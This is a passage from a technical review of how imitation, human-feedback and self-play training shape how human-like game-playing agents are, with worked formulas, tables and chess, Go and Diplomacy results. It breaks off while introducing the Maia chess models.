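# Imitation, human feedback and self-play in training game agents, and their effects on human-like play

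## The three training signals and the measures of human-like play

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses actions, such as moves in chess, orders to armies in the board game Diplomacy or button presses in a console game. Most current agents are neural networks, and researchers train them on recordings of human play, on people's judgements of the agent's behaviour, or on the results of games the agent plays against copies of itself. Training on results has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go, often with moves people find hard to understand. Training on recordings gives more recognisable moves, but in games that need long planning the agent is usually much weaker than the experts it copied. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) start from these two shortcomings in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* and look for ways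 to combine the methods. Combining them matters most when people must learn from an agent, practise against it or share a team with it.

### Agents, policies and rewards

A formal description of a game lists the possible situations (called states), the actions open to each player, a rule that gives the next state once the players have acted, and a reward for each player. In chess the reward usually comes only at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In other games a player may collect rewards along the way. A player may also see only part of the state, as in a card game with hidden hands.

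An agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Two chess policies may prefer the same move, one with 95% probability and the other with 40%, and over many games they will look like different players. A programmer can have the agent always play the policy's most probable action or draw an action at random in proportion to the probabilities.

### Copying recorded play

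Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict the action a human took in each recorded situation. Stanford's *Lecture 14* (2025), from a course on control, reduces it to two steps: collect demonstrations, then fit the policy to them. The usual yardstick for the fit is cross-entropy, the average over all recorded situations of

−log π(human's action | situation)

where π is the policy and the logarithm is the natural one. If the policy gave the human's move a probability of 0.6, the loss on that position is 0.51. If it gave the move a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The steep charge for treating as nearly impossible something that a person actually did pushes the policy towards the frequencies in the data, rare choices included.

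Cloning needs records that show both the situation and the action taken. Such records are plentiful in chess, where Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, processed about 5.2 billion games from Lichess, a free chess site. They can be scarce elsewhere. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, worked with 25 human demonstrations for each of four tasks with a simulated robot hand. These are control tasks rather than games in the ordinary sense, but the study is useful because it measured both success and human-likeness.

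Recordings don't show an agent what to do in situations the demonstrators never reached, and the agent's own small errors tend to lead it into those situations. Cross-entropy also has no term for success. In the door-opening task, the clone that Guo and colleagues trained opened the door in 2% of attempts, which they attribute to its learning to copy individual actions without being trained to achieve a successful outcome. Someone also has to decide whose play goes into the data. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers playing style in video games, raises the questions of which humans an agent should imitate and whether all human behaviour is an equally valid target. A clone trained on every player on a chess site, from beginners to masters, may not play like any of them.

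### Playing against copies

Self-play is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the agent plays copies of itself and the game's result supplies the reward. The copies can be current or past versions of the agent, under the definition in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The method needs the rules, a fast simulator and a great deal of computing, but no human data.

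In board games self-play usually goes together with search, which means looking ahead from the current position at decision time to improve on the policy's first choice. The standard technique for neural-network programs in chess and Go is Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations in many passes. On each pass it walks down from the current position, taking at every step the move a with the highest value of

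Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the program's current estimate of how well move a turns out, τ(a) is the probability the policy network gave the move before the search, n(a) is the number of earlier passes that tried it, N is the sum of n(a) over all moves, and c is a constant the programmer chooses. The program favors moves that have done well so far, or that have a substantial probability under the policy network and have been tried in few passes. When a pass reaches a new position, the network estimates the likely result, and the program updates Q for every move along the path. After a fixed number of passes, the program chooses its move according to the visit counts n(a).

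The setting c controls how far search departs from the policy that guides it. Jacob and colleagues explain that with a very large c, search returns roughly the policy's own probabilities, while with a c near zero it chooses the move with the highest estimated value. Search therefore has a built-in pull towards human play if the guiding policy is a clone of human players, but not if the policy came from self-play.

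DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone by combining search and self-play in a loop. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. A network that starts with random weights plays games against itself, using search to choose its moves. The network then learns to predict both the moves that the search chose and the result of each game. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the games played with it become the next round of training data. Generating the games takes by far the most computation, since each position typically requires hundreds of network evaluations.

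The results are given as Elo ratings. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score against the other. Monroe and colleagues estimate that human chess ratings range from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest.

The result of a game carries very little information about how it was played. A win by patient manoeuvring earns the same reward as a win by a baffling sacrifice, so the signal does not favour the one a person would choose. This may not hurt the agent's performance in a two-player game with strictly opposed interests, but it can do serious harm when the agent has partners, because success then depends on conventions. These are ways to coordinate that would work equally well, but only if everyone involved follows the same one. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the custom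 of local drivers even if another rule would have worked well among copies of itself.

### Learning from people's judgements

Some aims are hard to write down as a reward. A game designer may want a computer-controlled ally to move "naturally" but have no formula for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the usual loop. Researchers sample pairs of short stretches of the agent's recent behaviour and collect a judgement on which stretch in each pair is better. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that gives each stretch a score R. They train the policy to earn high scores, then sample new pairs from the changed agent.

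The link between scores and judgements is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the collected judgements most probable. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, liken the scores to Elo ratings. In both systems, only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

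RLHF therefore needs an agent whose behaviour is already worth comparing, and judges with time to watch it. The judgements do not record why a judge preferred one clip, and the reward model has to extrapolate to behaviour unlike anything the judges saw. The "human" in the method's name refers to the source of the judgements, so whether RLHF trains for human-like play depends on the question the judges are asked. "Which of these plays better?" and "Which of these looks more like a person?" would produce different reward models from the same clips, and only the second is meant to reward human-like play.

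### The usual order of training

Since each signal leaves gaps, developers commonly use them in sequence. They first clone a large and varied body of human play to get a policy that behaves sensibly in most situations. They then fine-tune it with the same supervised training on a smaller set of chosen demonstrations, such as games by strong players or runs at one particular task. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, with rewards from game results or a reward model. Cloning comes first because a cloned agent often reaches situations that earn a reward, while an agent that starts from random behaviour in a large three-dimensional world may almost never do so.

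Reinforcement learning can also destroy what cloning taught, so the last stage usually includes a penalty for leaving the clone. The fixed clone then serves as the anchor policy, and the penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's probabilities π and the anchor's probabilities τ:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) ), summed over all actions a

In words, it is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the logarithm of how much likelier each action is under the agent than under the anchor. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. The figure grows when the agent often does what the anchor would rarely do, and becomes infinite if the agent does something to which the anchor gives no probability. Swapping π and τ changes the result, so the direction matters. The agent's goal becomes

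average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where the weight λ (lambda) keeps play near the human anchor when it is high and favours reward when it is low.

Many systems depart from this sequence. AlphaZero skipped the human stages. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, kept them and added a KL penalty during self-play, more to encourage exploration and strategic variety than to make the agent play like people. Jacob and colleagues apply the penalty during search, when the agent chooses a move. Jelley and colleagues, who trained an agent on preferences in the console game *Bleeding Edge*, tried a KL term and found it unnecessary, probably because they retrained only the network's last layer, which kept the policy from drifting far.

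### Matching moves and matching distributions

The standard test of human-likeness in chess research is move-matching accuracy, which *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) defines as the fraction of positions in which the model's most likely legal move is the one the human played. The best published figure on one widely used set of fast Lichess games is 57.1%, achieved by Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained to predict the moves of players at a given rating. Such figures depend on the test set. This one leaves out the first ten moves of every game, which a model can easily memorise, and everything after a player first has under 30 seconds left, when human moves become erratic.

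People often choose different moves in the same position, which limits how often any agent can match them, so a score of 57% is better than it sounds. Suppose that in some position 60% of players choose move A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. An agent that always plays A will match the human move 60% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. An agent that chooses each move exactly as often as people do will match only 46% of the time, because the chance that it and a human pick the same move is (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.1).

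Standard move-matching accuracy doesn't distinguish the two agents, because it uses only each agent's most probable move, which is A for both. Siu and Istead therefore also report expected accuracy, the average probability that the model gave to the human's actual move. The table adds cross-entropy and a third agent that favours A more strongly than people do.

| Agent's probabilities for A, B, C | Move-matching accuracy | Expected accuracy | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
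|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 60% | 60% | infinite |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 60% | 53% | 1.00 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% (same as people) | 60% | 46% | 0.90 |

Expected accuracy ranks the perfect imitator last, and only cross-entropy ranks it first. The lowest possible cross-entropy here is 0.90, which is the entropy of the human distribution. Any excess over 0.90 is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the agent's.

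Real models show the same gap. In Siu and Istead's tests on fast games, Allie, a chess model trained on human games, has a move-matching accuracy of 56% and an expected accuracy of 44%. After extra training on clock times and other details of the game, the move-matching accuracy of their own system, UniMaia, fell from 55.5% to 54.7%, while its expected accuracy rose from 42.2% to 43.8%. The gain may be due to better calibration, as they say, but the table shows that a model can also raise its expected accuracy by putting more probability on its favoured move. Reporting cross-entropy would settle the question. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), a chess study on imitating individual players, reports both accuracy and perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy.

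*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* tests whether its model errs as badly and as often as people do. It samples moves from the model and measures how far each falls short of a strong engine's best move. Exact matches are rare when actions are continuous movements, so Guo and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance and dynamic time warping. The Wasserstein distance is roughly the smallest total change needed to turn one collection of behaviour into another. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses two sequences in time before comparing them.

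### Judges and partners

An agent can do well on all these measures and still seem odd to people, since a move that is plausible on its own may make no sense after the one before. Siu and Istead concede that their benchmarks do not settle whether people perceive an agent as human-like. Testing this requires human judges. In the most common design, a judge watches one clip of a person playing and one of an agent, then says which shows the person. If judges cannot tell the two apart, they will pick the agent half the time.

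*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) separates this test from a ranking test, in which judges compare agents with one another. An agent can score higher in a ranking test because its score includes wins over less human-like agents. Guo and colleagues' best agent won 71% of its comparisons in a ranking test that also included human clips, close to the 74% won by the human clips. When the 19 judges had to choose between that agent and a real person, they picked the agent only 39% of the time.

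The remaining measure is how well the agent does when playing with people. This can be the team's score in a cooperative game, or the agent's results in a game with human players whose actions it has to anticipate. It differs from looking human in a clip, because a partner has to respond to what this particular person just did and use the right conventions.

Testing agents with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a human proxy instead, a model trained on human play. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) examines what this substitution loses in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. Clones trained on 1,700 human games picked up the conventions that people share with self-play agents but missed patterns specific to people. For instance, the clones sometimes played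 a card they had received no hint about, as people do, but not in the same situations. The result covers plain cloning on a small dataset. The proxies used in the field learned from nearly 150,000 games and had further training, so they may do better. Still, a high score with a proxy is weaker evidence than a high score with people.

### Strength and popularity

Playing strength is separate from all of these measures. On the same fast-game positions, a strong Leela Chess Zero network picks the human's move 41% of the time, while Allie picks it 56% of the time. In the robot-hand tasks, Guo and colleagues found that judges mistook their behavioural clone and RLPD, a reinforcement-learning agent, for a person in 24% of trials each, although the clone succeeded at the tasks 11% of the time and RLPD 68%. Another agent, trained on reward alone, opened the door in 43% of attempts, but judges almost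 never mistook it for a person.

An agent's popularity is also separate from how human-like it is. People may enjoy a partner that never makes a human mistake, or prefer an opponent more patient than any person they have met. Preference training can also require a departure from human play. In *Bleeding Edge*, human players leave the starting area by three different routes, and Jelley and colleagues aimed to make their agent always take the same one. An agent that does so fully satisfies the stated preference, but its distribution over routes is further from the human one than the clone's.

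## What each objective rewards, in theory

The *Bleeding Edge* developers wanted their agent to depart from the human mix of routes. Training can also cause unintended departures from human play. One way to predict them is to work out which policy each objective would produce if training succeeded completely, with unlimited data and a network able to represent any policy. Real training falls short of this ideal, but the ideal shows which way each objective pushes the agent.

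### Reward with a penalty for leaving the human anchor

Take a single decision, and let Q(a) be the average reward that follows action a. With the human clone τ as the anchor, the goal is to find the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / τ(a) )

Since Q(a) equals λ · log exp(Q(a)/λ), it can move inside the second sum, which turns the objective into

−λ · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / (τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)) )

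The quantities τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper policy:

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

The objective can be written as λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best choice is π = π\*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the result from this property of the KL divergence alone and describes how control theorists and machine-learning researchers found the formula independently. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it using calculus.

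Under the formula, the ratio of the agent's probabilities for any two actions is the human ratio multiplied by exp(difference in value / λ). Suppose people choose moves A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the moves are worth 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so people play the best move least often. The table gives the best policy for several values of λ.

| λ | Agent's probabilities for A, B, C | Average reward | Cross-entropy with human moves | Move-matching accuracy |
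|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the anchor itself) | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.06 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 1 | 56%, 31%, 13% | 0.07 | 0.90 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 18%, 24%, 59% | 0.20 | 1.53 | 10% |
| 0.03 | under 0.1%, 0.4%, 99.6% | 0.30 | 6.60 | 10% |

The policy changes smoothly as λ falls, but move-matching accuracy drops abruptly from 60% to 10% at a λ of about 0.17, where C overtakes A as the agent's most probable move. Below that λ, accuracy stays at 10% while cross-entropy keeps rising steeply. Two studies of the same agent could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a lower λ had made it less human-like, because they used different measures.

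The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing λ by ten, so a λ of 0.1 in one game cannot be compared with a λ of 0.1 in another without accounting for that scale.

The table also assumes that the anchor plays exactly as people do. If the clone is weaker than the people it copied, because they look ahead and it does not, putting some weight on reward can bring the agent closer to human play. The tree search described earlier approximates a similar rule, with the KL divergence reversed.

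If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the policy does too, however good the action is. When several actions tie for best and λ is very small, the policy plays almost only those actions, in the same proportions as people do. For example, if A and B both win, C loses, and people choose A twice as often as B, the policy approaches 67% A and 33% B. In theory, an agent can therefore be as strong as possible and still choose among its winning moves the way people do.

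That second result is fragile. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network cannot represent the ideal policy, a small λ pushes it towards an ever narrower set of successful outputs and removes most of the anchor's variety. This prediction is qualitative and concerns language models, but it may also apply to game agents, since their networks are imperfect too. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to maximising average reward. On that account, a KL penalty counteracts the narrowing without removing its cause, and developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

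### Copying: compounding errors, averages and mistaken identity

Cross-entropy is lowest for a perfect imitator, so the cloning objective does not pull an agent away from human-like play. Differences from human play arise from limited data and from using a predictor to choose actions.

Suppose a clone has a 1% chance of erring at each step until its first error, then gets every later step wrong. It will get 7.2 steps wrong on average in a game of 40 steps, and 25.3 in a game of 80, about three and a half times as many. A clone that recovered at once would average 0.4 and 0.8 wrong steps. When errors are rare, the expected number of wrong steps for the clone that never recovers is roughly half the error rate times the square of the game's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the example of a learner that cannot recover to explain compounding errors. It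 also proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert during training.

The further assumptions matter a lot. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies clones that are trained with cross-entropy and use the same network at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the bound on the clone's loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task, even when rewards arrive at every step. If the total reward also has a fixed range, as in a game scored only by its result, the bound need not grow with length.

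People are less consistent. For experts who vary their choices, Foster and colleagues prove that when rewards arrive at every step, error growth with the square of the task's length is unavoidable in general. The growth is only proportional to length under a condition that roughly means mistakes can be repaired. Their proofs also assume that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beam Rider*, longer tasks did not make the clone worse, but the expert was a program trained by reinforcement learning. How badly errors compound for clones of people therefore depends on the game, particularly on how easily players can recover from mistakes.

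A second difficulty is that most clones learn from many players at once. If 40% of players find the right move in a position and the other 60% are spread evenly over six mistakes, a clone that always plays its most probable move will be right every time, although most of the players it copied were wrong. Jacob and colleagues cite this "averaging away" of individual mistakes to explain why the weakest of the Maia chess clones appear to outperform the players they imitate when they stick closely to their most probable moves. The clones of stronger players play worse than the players they imitate, so averaging can't be the only factor.

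Drawing moves at random in proportion to their probabilities restores human mistakes but does not reproduce individual players' styles. Suppose half of all players attack at every opportunity and the other half always defend. A clone that sees only the current position, and cannot tell from it what the player did before, will attack half the time. Over ten decisions, it will make the same choice every time in only about one game in 500, whereas every player in the data did so in every game. A measure that scores decisions one at a time would not detect this difference, because the clone's probabilities are exactly right for each decision.

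An obvious remedy is to give the model the earlier moves, so that it can infer what kind of player it is predicting. The third difficulty arises when the model chooses the moves itself, because it then bases this inference on its own earlier moves instead of a real player's.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) analyses what happens when a developer asks a predictive model for the moves of a player who goes on to win. In its example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and any other sequence loses.

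The training data come from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a heart, and half of those win. The other half start with a diamond, but only a quarter of those choose the two more diamonds they need to win. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that perfectly predicts winners' choices will start with a heart two thirds of the time. Starting with a heart is a poor choice for the model, because if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more and be certain to win. It chooses the first card as though a random player would choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. More data of the same kind would not help, since the model's predictions are already perfect.

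Repeated retraining on the model's own successful games provably helps. In the card game, the share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, with the odds doubling each time. In a test on noughts and crosses, a model trained on all 255,168 possible games played an opponent that moved at random. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the model's average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. The measured incoherence did not fall, but the theorem guarantees a fall only in the long run, and only for small games that end after a fixed number of steps.

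Hidden information causes a related fault, the "auto-suggestive delusion". A trader with private information buys a share only when it is about to rise. A model trained on the trader's record, without the private information, learns that profit follows every purchase. When the model buys at random, it still predicts a profit. In a test with a simulated padlock, the experts in the data knew the whole code, but the model had no way to learn part of it. Retraining the model on its own attempts cut Douglas and colleagues' measure of the delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed, from 16% to 17%. The retraining made the model's predictions less confident without giving it any more information about the code. Clones in card games and strategy games face the same risk whenever the players saw or knew something that was not recorded.

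Learning from its own results makes the agent more coherent and a better player by moving it away from the human play it started from. The people in the card game's data start with a diamond half the time, but the retrained agent will end up doing so every time.

### Winning against copies

In self-play on a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent plays against a copy of itself that can exploit any weakness in its policy. With suitable algorithms, this training reaches a minimax equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can against the strongest possible reply. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a balanced game, an agent that plays its side of the equilibrium will not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. A game may have many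 equilibria, but all have the same value, and an agent that has learned one is safe against an opponent that has learned another.

A safe policy doesn't necessarily exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Against a person who plays rock half the time, that policy only breaks even, while one that favoured paper would come out ahead. The equilibrium policy isn't human-like either, because it plays rock less often than the person does. The guarantee of safety also depends on the algorithm. If each copy of the agent switches to whatever beats the other's latest policy, the copies can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without settling on the equilibrium. For many methods, the proof covers only the average of all the policies the agent used during training.

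There is no such guarantee when the players are partners. In a simple hypothetical game, two players each choose A or B, and both score 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. In this example, 90% of people choose A.

| Agent | How often it chooses A | Average score with its own copy | Average score with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play that settled on A | 100% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Self-play that settled on B | 0% | 1 | 0.1 |
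| Perfect clone of people | 90% | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The first two agents earn the same reward throughout training, so more computing power would not make self-play more likely to produce one than the other. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest real case, since an agent that learned from scratch to communicate with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

In the third row, the clone is a worse partner than the agent that always chooses A, even though it copies people perfectly, because one time in ten it picks the less common convention, as people do. The best reply to a human population therefore need not resemble that population. Bakhtin and colleagues build this into their Diplomacy agent. It models the other players as staying fairly close to the human anchor, then chooses its own move with a lower λ.

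Adding a KL penalty to self-play helps to select the human convention, but only if the penalty is strong enough. Let p be the probability that the copy chooses A. Choosing A is then worth p and choosing B is worth 1 − p. With the clone as the anchor, the human odds are 9 to 1, and the agent's odds of choosing A become

9 · exp( (2p − 1) / λ )

Training can settle wherever these odds match p. If λ is above about 0.18, this happens only at a policy that strongly favours A. Below that, convention B becomes stable again. With a λ of 0.1, for example, copies that choose A only 0.04% of the time will stay at that rate. An agent that starts as a clone, with p at 0.9, will still move towards A. Starting from a clone offers less protection in larger games, because they contain many conventions at once. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues found that self-play that started from a human clone but had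 no penalty still drifted away from play compatible with people.

### Pleasing the judges

RLHF takes its reward from people's judgements. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two styles' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. Suppose people use two styles of play, X and Y, equally often, but prefer X in 60% of comparisons. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so X's score must be log 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than Y's.

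An agent that simply maximises this score will always play X, however small the majority that prefers it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the judges split 51 to 49.

With a KL penalty, the choice rule applies. People play X and Y equally often, so the agent's odds of playing X over Y are 1.5 raised to the power 1/λ. The agent plays X 60% of the time when λ is 1 and about 98% of the time when λ is 0.1. The 60% figure matches the judges' split, and Xiao and colleagues show that such a match requires both a λ of 1 and an anchor that uses the options equally. If people played X only 20% of the time, the agent would play it 27% of the time with a λ of 1 and about 94% with a λ of 0.1.

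Even an agent that matches the judges' preferences exactly would choose X 60% of the time, while people choose it only 50% of the time when they play. Keeping the agent within one percentage point of that 50% would take a λ of about 10. Xiao and colleagues treat the anchor's influence as a bias because they want a language model that reproduces the judges' preferences. They replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in their main comparison cut the mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. For a developer who wants human-like play instead, the anchor's influence is useful because it pulls the agent towards the choices people make when they play.

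The same problem arises if the judges are asked which option looks more like a person. If 60% choose X, an agent trained on that score without a penalty will again play X every time. Each clip may be convincing, but a group of such agents would have none of the variety of a group of people.

The Bradley–Terry model also makes assumptions about the judges. It puts all behaviour on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. It gives the same scores whether 60% of judges always choose X or every judge chooses X 60% of the time. A designer might want two different agents in the first case, where judges have firm and opposite tastes, but only one in the second, where they share a mild preference.

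### Self-play that imitates

So far, self-play has meant a contest whose result does not depend on how people play. In language-model research, the term also covers self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which instead trains a model to imitate reference answers. The model answers prompts for which the developers already have good answers, possibly written by people. Training then raises the probability of those reference answers relative to the model's own answers. The updated model generates new answers, and the process repeats.

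*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this procedure is a form of adversarial imitation learning, which is a game between a policy and a reward function. The reward function is trained to score the demonstrations above the policy's output, while the policy is trained to earn high scores. The game ends when the policy's output has the same distribution as the demonstrations, because no reward function can then separate the two. If people wrote the demonstrations, the policy's target is human behaviour.

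In the game with two conventions, result-based self-play ends with the agent choosing A every time or B every time. Adversarial imitation of people would end with the agent choosing A 90% of the time, as a clone does. The source of the reward, rather than playing against copies, is therefore what takes an agent away from human play. Li and colleagues also fit several preference-based self-play methods into the same framework. In those methods, preferred answers replace the demonstrations, so the target is no longer recorded human behaviour.

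The proof assumes that the model can represent the demonstrators' policy, and it covers the average of the models from all rounds, although developers normally use the last one. Li and colleagues' experiments measured ability on standard language benchmarks, not how closely the models' answers resembled those of the demonstrators. Their own variant raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a set of science questions from 51.6 to 57.1 in three rounds.

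### The same rule as a model of people

Economists use a similar choice rule to describe people. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) assumes that players choose according to expected payoff but make errors, and that they expect everyone else to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's error-prone choices are consistent with everyone else's.

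In the most common version of quantal response, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). This is the agent's rule with a uniform anchor, which gives every action the same probability. (Economists usually write λ for the inverse of this quantity, so their large values mean few errors.) With values of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and a λ of 0.1, a quantal responder plays the three moves 4%, 11% and 84% of the time. The human anchor in the earlier table changes these to 18%, 24% and 59%, because it adds information about which moves people tend to consider. Jacob and colleagues therefore describe their method for Diplomacy as a generalisation of quantal response.

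The idea is psychologically plausible because people make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. As errors disappear, the model approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The model has also fitted behaviour in many laboratory games where the Nash equilibrium alone fitted poorly.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if a researcher is free to choose how the errors are distributed, quantal response equilibrium can match any pattern of behaviour in a single game, as long as every action has some probability. This holds even if the errors must be independent across actions, or must all follow the same distribution. The usual version, which has a single parameter, is much more restrictive. For a player with three actions, it allows only the combinations of frequencies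 that lie on a narrow set of curves. A good fit is therefore evidence about people only to the extent that such restrictions are right, and Haile and colleagues recommend testing them across related games.

The human-anchored rule is even more flexible. With a large λ it can reproduce any set of human frequencies, because the anchor already contains them. It also needs a value for each action, and a value from a strong chess engine may be very different from what a beginner believes. A single λ treats a player with ten seconds left the same as one with ten minutes. A move that looks like an error may not be one, because the error term can stand for anything the player cares about that the model omits, as Haile and colleagues note. For example, a chess player who enjoys risky sacrifices may know that they are unsound. The mathematics cannot show whether people choose in anything like this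 way. A more demanding test is to fix one λ for all positions and predict human moves in games the model has never seen.

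## Predicting recorded human moves in chess and Go

Most of the evidence from this kind of test comes from chess and Go, because both games have large archives of human play. Researchers set aside some of the recorded games before training, then measure the trained agent's move-matching accuracy on them. Many split the data by date. In Go, for example, Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016.

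In this design, the human players' moves determine every position the agent is tested on. If the agent makes an odd choice on move 12, it is still tested on move 13 from the position the humans reached. The score therefore cannot reflect the compounding errors that theory predicts for clones, however badly those errors would affect a full game.

### Clones and self-play in Go

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. The researchers first trained a clone on about 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It matched the human move in 57.0% of held-out positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. They then trained a copy of the clone further by self-play against randomly chosen earlier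 versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. When neither network used search, the self-play version won more than 80% of its games against the clone.

AlphaGo itself uses search, and either network could serve as the policy τ that guides it. The weaker clone worked better in this role. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one, but they did not test this separately. The search formula makes the explanation plausible, since a move with τ close to zero gets few passes and the search may miss it even if it is good.

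AlphaGo played better, however, when its estimate of who would win was based on the self-play network's games than when it was based on the clone's. Self-play also made up for a shortage of human games. A network trained to predict the winner from human games memorised them, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. AlphaGo therefore relied on human games to suggest candidate moves and mainly on self-play to evaluate positions.

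The next version, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it from random play and, for comparison, trained a network of the same design on the KGS games. They tested both on a separate collection of professional games.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
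|---|---|---|
| Clone | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The clone was better at predicting moves, but the self-play program overtook the player built on the clone within 24 hours of training. The first two networks have the same design, so the 5.3-point gap between them is probably due to the training data. Judging by these errors, the self-play networks were better at predicting who won the professionals' games, although the paper's main text says the opposite. Judging who is ahead and predicting a person's next move therefore seem to be separate skills.

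In the third row, the larger network trained for much longer than the smaller one yet matched more professional moves, so more self-play does not always go with less human-like play. Professionals often find the best move, so an agent can agree with them more often as it gets stronger. The two networks differed in both size and training time, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each. During training, AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations.

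All these accuracies are for the network alone. Adding search raised the larger version's rating from 3,055 to 5,185 Elo, but these figures do not measure how often the program would have matched human moves with search.

Jacob and colleagues later ran a similar check on KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. They tested three of its networks, ranging in strength from upper amateur to superhuman, which matched about 35%, 43% and 43% of professional moves. Jacob and colleagues' own clone matched 57.8%.

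### Maia and the chess engines

Chess programs have long offered weakened settings for human opponents, which raises the question of whether a weakened engine plays like a weak human player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) compared versions of Leela and of Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, with Maia, a family of nine networks that imitate human players at ratings from 1100 to 1900, in steps of 100. Each network learned only from games between Lichess players in its rating band.

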